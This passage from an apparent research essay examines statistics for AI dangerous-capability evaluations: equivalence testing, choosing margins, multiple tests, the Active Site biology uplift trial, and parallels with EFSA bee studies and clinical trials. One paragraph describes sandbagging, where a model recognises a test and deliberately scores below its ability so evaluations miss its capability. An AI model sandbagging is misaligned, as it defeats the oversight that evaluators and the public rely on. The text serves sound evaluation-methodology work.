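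Pooling the attempts is better even for an honest developer, provided that it fixes the total number of runs in advance. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 and the developer makes five attempts, each with 28 runs per model. A harmless model has an 88% chance of passing at least one attempt, and almost the same chance, 87%, of passing a single test on all 140 runs. For a dangerous model, the chances are 23% and 5%.

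### Testing several capabilities

If a developer decides separately about each of ten capabilities, the Bonferroni correction reduces α to 0.5% in each test. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against corrections this strict in uplift trials because they can hide real risks. Their advice is right for t-tests, where a smaller α makes it harder to flag a model. In the 28-run example, the correction would raise the t-test's false-clearance rate from 20% to 53% for each capability. In an equivalence test, a smaller α instead makes it harder to clear a model, so the same correction lowers the false-clearance rate from 5% to 0.5% and raises the false-alarm rate to 53%.

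A developer that will release the model only if it passes every test needs no correction for multiple tests, because a dangerous model would have to wrongly pass the test for the capability that makes it dangerous. This rule again makes false alarms more likely. A harmless model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% requires 98% power in each test, and therefore 61 runs per model for each capability instead of 28.

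The rule must require *every* test to pass. If the developer runs ten tests of the same capability and relies on whichever one clears the model, this has the same effect as making repeated attempts at one test.

### Errors that more runs do not reduce

Besides misjudging the uncertainty in their measurements, evaluators can measure the wrong quantity. Suppose a model gives a skilled attacker a gain of 10 points, but the evaluators' prompts and tools bring out only 5. With 28 runs per model and a standard deviation of 15, the model passes the equivalence test 35% of the time. With 112 runs, it passes 80% of the time, and with 2,800 runs, practically always. Because the measured gain really is below the margin, more runs make the evaluators more likely to reach the wrong conclusion about the attacker's gain.

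**Weak elicitation.** Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method can show whether evaluators have brought out everything a model can do. One model's success at exploiting software flaws rose from 5% to 71% with better supporting software, and reached 100% when it had several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle rule out misuse, but only if they are better than attackers at getting results from the model. Evaluators might gain that advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task. They would lose it if the model's weights were published or stolen.

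Comparing two models does not remove this problem. The errors partly cancel if the evaluators under-elicit both models, but they may have spent months adapting their tools to the older model and only days on the new one. UK AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and in October it explained why it analyses the transcripts of its agent evaluations. A transcript can show, for example, that an agent failed because a tool crashed, in which case the low score is weak evidence about its ability.

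A model may recognise a test and deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model with a true gain of 20 points over the reference model deliberately matches the reference model's score in three runs out of four, its average measured gain is 5 points. Extra runs or benchmarks help little if the model follows the same policy in all of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses information theory to argue that if a single policy determines the model's behaviour whenever it detects a test, the combined results cannot carry more information than that policy allows.

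Evaluators can try to recover hidden abilities by training the model on correct solutions. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work for known software flaws, but nobody can supply training examples of attacks that humans have not discovered. Evaluations of familiar dangers are therefore easier to check than evaluations of new ones.

**Tasks that do not represent the danger.** Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon, so they use safer substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking a substitute by measuring how well it predicts performance on similar tasks, and give an R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient result. R² is the share of the variation in one score that another score explains, so a substitute could meet this standard and leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. That seems too weak to support a claim that a weapon is out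 of reach. Researchers can also run this check only on tasks that are safe to perform, so they still have to assume that the relationship extends to making a real weapon.

Neither α nor the confidence interval accounts for these errors, but evaluators can make a rough allowance for them. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that one of these errors completely hides a dangerous gain. With 112 runs per model, a standard deviation of 15 and a true gain of 10 points, the overall chance of false clearance is then 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%. Reducing α from 5% to 1% lowers it to 10.9%. Leaving α at 5% and halving the chance of a hidden gain lowers it to 9.8%, so in this example improving elicitation and tasks can reduce false clearance more than a stricter test.

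## How large a difference may be called negligible, and what would published trials then show?

An equivalence test limits the risk of clearing a model whose gain is at least as large as the margin. It gives no protection against smaller gains, so its guarantee is only useful if the margin is well chosen. Suppose the evaluators set the margin at 10 points, but a gain of 5 is enough to help an attacker. With 112 runs per model and a standard deviation of 15, a test that works as designed will clear a model with a gain of 5 points 80% of the time.

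They could lower the margin to 5 points, but halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the margin.

| Margin | Runs per model for 80% power at a gain of zero |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 7 |
| 10 points | 28 |
| 5 points | 112 |
| 2 points | 696 |
| 1 point | 2,783 |

A developer who persuades the evaluators to accept a margin of 20 instead of 10 needs only a quarter as many runs and has an easier test to pass. Evaluators therefore need a reason for the margin that they can defend to someone who would prefer a different one.

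### Margins measured in standard deviations

When a scale has no obvious meaning, researchers often express differences as multiples of the standard deviation. Campbell (2022), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, criticises published advice to set the equivalence margin this way, for example at half the standard deviation observed in the data. A hypothesis has to be about the population, but a margin calculated from the sample changes whenever somebody repeats the experiment.

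If the evaluators in the AI example set the margin at two thirds of the standard deviation they observe, noisier scores make a dangerous model easier to clear, as they do with a t-test. When the standard deviation is 30 instead of 15, the margin grows from 10 points to 20. With 28 runs per model, the cutoff for clearing the model is then 6.8 points, when it should be −3.2, and a model with a gain of 10 points passes 35% of the time. At a standard deviation of 45, it passes 51% of the time.

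The usual test is wrong even if danger should be measured in standard deviations, which would justify a wider margin when scores vary more. It treats the margin as a known number and ignores the error in estimating it. Campbell's simulations suggest that this raises the type I error rate above its nominal level in large samples and slightly reduces power in small ones. The effect is minor in the AI example, where a model whose gain is exactly two thirds of the true standard deviation would pass about 4.7% of the time with 28 runs per model and 5.4% with 2,800.

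Campbell's remedy is to test the gain divided by the true standard deviation, and to take the cutoff from the noncentral t distribution, which allows for error in estimating both the gain and the standard deviation. This makes the error rate correct, but the test still can't rule out a gain of 10 points. Campbell advises researchers to use scales with meaningful units whenever they can. Evaluators who can only set a margin in standard deviations should convert it to points before the runs, using an earlier estimate of the standard deviation, and then keep it fixed.

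### Working back from the harm

The most direct way to justify a margin is to ask how much extra harm a gain of that size would cause. Suppose that 20 people a year try to make a certain weapon, and that society would accept at most one additional success every ten years. That is 0.1 additional successes a year among 20 attempts, so the margin is an increase of half a percentage point in the chance of success.

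Only this method connects the margin to the reason for having one, but its inputs are mostly guesses, because nobody knows how many people will try or how a score on a safe substitute task translates into success with a real weapon. The resulting margin may also be too small to test. If about 5% of participants succeed in both groups of an uplift trial, ruling out an increase of half a percentage point with 80% power requires about 23,500 people per group.

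Developers have mostly avoided giving a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that one developer's safety framework sets its thresholds at "material uplift", to be measured in controlled trials, but does not define how much uplift is material.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. A ratio is easy to understand and lets researchers compare tasks with different scales. But a fivefold improvement could mean going from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, which would have very different consequences. The sample size also depends on the starting point. At the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 64 people per group, while detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes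 about 389.

If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has made a new group of people capable of harm. That makes sense if many people with AI succeed, but in a small trial, one lucky participant with AI could make the ratio infinite.

### Working back from the decision

Evaluators can also base the margin on the smallest difference that would lead anyone to act. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) registered a margin of 2 percentage points in advance, as the smallest difference that could affect a deployment decision. The study used 60,112 scored answers to compare six models' scores on four safety benchmarks with and without three kinds of scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and, for example, splits its work into smaller tasks.

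Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, and the third lowered it by 7.3 points. With so much data, all three differences were statistically significant, so a significance test alone would have put the scaffolds in the same category. The two smaller differences passed the equivalence test, while the third was well outside the margin.

However, the averages hid much larger differences. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct use on a single benchmark met the 2-point margin. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. Similarly, losses in some dangerous capabilities could offset a large gain in another if the margin applied only to their average, so evaluators should set a margin for each capability.

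The main objection to this method is that the margin depends on who sets it. A developer eager to release a model may sincerely believe that only a 20-point gain would change its plans. An outside body would therefore need to set or at least approve the margin. Gringras's 2-point margin for safety benchmarks can't simply be carried over to a test of hacking or biology.

Some researchers choose a margin partly by what their data can detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, also uses 2 points, which it describes as the smallest margin its paired comparisons can show. It advises anyone for whom errors are more serious to use a smaller one. That advice matters for dangerous capabilities, because if the study's precision determines the margin, a developer who does fewer runs gets a more lenient test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026),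 a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as an energy budget or a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. The 10 points in the AI example would not meet that standard without further argument.

### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, think that researchers should usually report the upper confidence bound, which is the smallest margin the data support, instead of testing against a single margin. In an article for a general scientific audience, they point out that asking an expert does not solve the problem, because if no natural margin exists, "no expert or convention can make one appear".

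They base their case on what a decision maker can do with the result. Suppose a larger gain always means more harm, and the evaluators report a bound of 7.3 points. Anyone can then work out how much harm a gain of 7.3 points would do under a particular decision, such as releasing the model with certain safeguards. The method guarantees that, at least 95% of the time, the real harm will not exceed that amount. A pass at 10 points is equally useful only if all gains below 10 are equally harmless and all gains above it equally harmful.

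Critics object that this is no longer a test. Campbell and Gustafson observed in 2021 that the data always reject a margin chosen this way, because the researcher picked it from the margins the data reject. Ng argued in 2003 that an identical second experiment would reject the same margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning accept both points but consider them irrelevant, since they never claim to have tested that margin and the confidence bound is still correct.

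An ordinary 95% bound is valid only if people chose 95% beforehand, not if they looked at the bounds for several error rates and picked the one they liked. Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that, like the ratio L in Wald's sequential test, is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. They calculate an e-value for every margin, and for each error rate α they report the smallest margin whose e-value reaches 1/α. People may then choose α after seeing the curve. The guarantee is then that the actual error rate divided by the chosen α is at most 1 on average.

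This freedom makes the bounds wider. In the evaluation with 112 runs per model and a measured gain of 4 points, the ordinary 95% bound is 7.3 points. A simple e-value designed for the same error rate gives 8.9, and the same curve gives 10.2 at a 1% error rate.

Someone still has to decide whether 7.3 points is acceptable, and a developer who has already seen the number will tend to accept it. It seems best for an outside body to set the margin in advance, based on the decision the evaluation will inform and the best available estimate of harm, and for the evaluators to publish the bound whether or not the model passes.

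### How Europe tests pesticides on bees

European pesticide regulation has already faced the question of whether studies must demonstrate harm or safety. Manufacturers place honeybee colonies near treated and untreated fields and compare how many bees each colony has at the end. For years, researchers looked for a significant difference, and a study that found none often counted as evidence of safety. In 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) asked for enough sites to give 80% power to detect a 7% reduction in colony size. Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment*, report that this requirement did not work. An analysis of 63 studies of neonicotinoid insecticides found that none had adequate power to detect a 7% reduction, and fewer than 27% could have detected a reduction of more than 35%.

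In non-binding guidance from 2023, EFSA recommended a one-sided equivalence test with a margin of 10%. A pesticide counts as "low risk" only if the study rules out a reduction in colony size of 10% or more, and EFSA treats every other result as "high risk". It based the margin on how much healthy colonies naturally vary in size, the approach that risk managers from the member states preferred. The margin stays at 10% however noisy a study is, unlike a margin calculated from each new sample.

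EFSA set α at 20%, so a pesticide that reduces colonies by exactly 10% has a one in five chance of passing. The chance is lower for more harmful pesticides and close to zero for one that reduces colonies by 35%. The high α makes the studies affordable, since an α of 5% would require about 2.2 times as many sites for the same power. Still, 20% seems generous, because manufacturers usually do these field studies only after laboratory tests have suggested a risk. The same α would be hard to defend in a test of whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon.

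Hotopp and colleagues, a group of risk assessors from industry and government, objected in 2024 that too many harmless pesticides would fail the test. To allow for natural variation, they proposed comparing the treated colonies with the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for the untreated colonies, instead of with the untreated colonies' average. More harmless pesticides passed this version of the test.

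Wintermantel and colleagues compared the two tests by simulating 5,000 field studies for each setting, with six colonies at each site. The table shows how often a pesticide that exceeds the 10% limit would pass as low risk.

| True reduction in colony size | EFSA's test | Hotopp's test, 6 sites per group | Hotopp's test, 10 sites per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | under 20% | about 50% | 48% |
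| 15% | under 20% | about 33% | 26% |

Hotopp's test was no better than EFSA's at telling harmful pesticides from harmless ones. When Wintermantel and colleagues lowered its nominal α to about 2%, it gave the same protection as EFSA's test at 20% and failed just as many harmless pesticides. The nominal α had to be lowered because Hotopp's test moves the baseline to the end of its confidence interval, which widens the margin. By the normal approximation, if both groups are equally noisy, the margin widens by 1.16 standard errors of the difference, so a test with a nominal α of 20% passes a pesticide exactly at the limit 63% of the time.

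The test also creates a bad incentive, because noisier results from the untreated colonies lower the baseline and make the pesticide easier to approve. AI evaluators would make the same mistake if they compared a new model with the upper confidence bound for the reference model's score.

The complaint about cost was partly justified. A pesticide with no effect needs about nine sites per group for an 80% chance of passing, but one that reduces colonies by 5%, which is within the limit, needs about 34. Adjusting for how many bees each colony had at the start reduces these numbers to six or seven and about 25, respectively. The 2013 rule, which nobody followed, would have required even more sites, 41 per group or 29 with the adjustment.

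### What the Active Site trial can rule out

The 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS cites is the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with the practical work of making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters for dangerous requests turned off.

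Participants received goals but no instructions, and used harmless materials. The main outcome was how many completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Detecting that difference of 21.6 percentage points with 90% power at a one-sided 5% level required about 75 people per group.

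Far fewer succeeded, with five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completing the three tasks. The difference was not significant. The table gives these results and those for four separate tasks. Its last two columns compare Hong and colleagues' 95% intervals with two possible margins, an increase of 10 percentage points and a doubling of the success rate.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points, 95% interval | Ratio, 95% interval | Rules out +10 points? | Rules out a doubling? |
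|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −9.9 to 6.9 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Yes | No |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | −1.8 to 28.1 | 0.97 to 1.62 | No | Yes |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | −14.9 to 9.2 | 0.42 to 1.69 | Yes | Yes |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | −5.2 to 17.8 | 0.72 to 3.29 | No | No |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | −5.6 to 13.4 | 0.57 to 4.43 | No | No |

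A one-sided equivalence test at α = 5% uses the upper end of the 90% interval, which is slightly lower. For the three core tasks together, the same method gives an upper bound of about 5.4 points. The data therefore rule out the 21.6-point increase that the planners expected, and also a 10-point increase, but not one of 5 or 2 points. As a ratio, the upper bound is about 2.2, which rules out the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example but not a doubling. These bounds are approximate because so few people succeeded, and an exact method would probably give somewhat higher ones.

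Whether the trial is reassuring thus depends on a margin that nobody fixed beforehand, and on whether that margin is a difference or a ratio. The core-task result is reassuring if the margin is 10 points, but not if it is a doubling. The cell culture result is reassuring only if the margin is a doubling, because so many people in the internet group succeeded that even a 28-point increase falls well short of doubling the rate. Anyone choosing between the two scales now could pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

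Hong and colleagues say that the trial was underpowered because completion rates were low. They calculate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% completion to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling. They are right about relative effects, but low rates make a given absolute difference easier to detect, because pass/fail results vary less when successes are rare. If AI had raised completion from 6.6% by the 21.6 percentage points the trial was planned to detect, power would have been well over 90%. With completion near 6% in both groups, a trial of this size also has about an 83% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

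Smaller margins require much larger trials. At the same completion rate, a trial would need 279 people per group to rule out an increase of 5 points with 80% power, and 1,744 per group to rule out an increase of 2 points.

### What Hong and colleagues concluded

The published analysis tested for a difference and did not use the margins above. Hong and colleagues concluded that AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase beginners' completion of complex laboratory work but were associated with a modest benefit. They point out that people with AI did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

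Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks, including an introductory one on measuring small volumes of liquid, in a Bayesian model that they chose after seeing the data. In this model, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They use the upper end much like a data-dependent margin when they write that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. That limit applies only to a typical single task, however, and assumes that the tasks resemble each other. Small improvements can also multiply across stages. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent stages, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7.

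Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models are now more than a year old. Two in five people in the AI group also never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more skilled users might have got more help. Changing the equivalence margin cannot correct for such weak elicitation.

### Are other trials large enough?

Even small trials could detect some large effects, but most uplift trials are too small to show that an effect is absent. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The trials ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. At the median size, with 55 people per group, the smallest margin that gives an equivalence test 80% power is 24 percentage points if the success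 rate is near 50%, and 11 points if it is near 6%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial of beginners doing biology tasks on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people who could program did longer tasks, typically one each. Even if all 47 had attempted the same pass/fail task in two roughly equal groups, with half of each group succeeding, the upper confidence bound on the difference in success rates would have been 24 percentage points. The other ten answered many questions, but any claim about beginners in general would still rest on a sample of ten people. Trials of this size can detect a large benefit from AI, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

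The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed did not name sample size as a main problem. They talked about other difficulties, such as models that change during a trial, control groups that secretly use AI, and attackers whom nobody can recruit, so Paskov and colleagues left statistical errors out of their framework. One interviewee recommended estimating the size of an effect, which an equivalence test requires anyway, instead of only testing its direction. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, list inadequate samples among the faults of published studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots because their own guesses about how many beginners would succeed were so far off. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed were also far off, expecting on average that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

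Money may not be the main obstacle to larger trials. A METR post by one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one leading biology benchmark. Finding skilled staff was harder, and four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year. Time is also short, because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The post therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker tests in between. This would work only for releases that a developer can reverse. The post also gives an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change the assessment of risk, which is the closest anyone involved in the trial has come to naming a margin. The data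 comfortably rule out an increase that large, but the figure was given after the results were known.

### Borrowing the rules of clinical trials

Standards for such claims are stricter in medicine. According to Koobs and Koning, international guidelines for drug trials require researchers to fix the margin in advance and justify it conservatively on both statistical and clinical grounds. The European Medicines Agency kept this approach in draft rules in 2025.

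AI researchers have begun to adopt parts of clinical-trial practice. Gringras borrowed equivalence testing and blinded scoring, and registered the main study publicly before collecting the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends non-inferiority designs whenever the claim is that something is no worse than an alternative. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to keep a confidential register of uplift studies, where independent reviewers would check each design before data collection begins.

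Such a register would be a natural place to set the margin. Reviewers could ask whether it is a difference or a ratio, which decision it relates to, and how large a trial it requires, before anyone knows which margin would clear the model. A superiority trial like Active Site's would need few changes. Its planners already had to state the effect they hoped to detect, and they would also have to state the largest effect they would treat as negligible.
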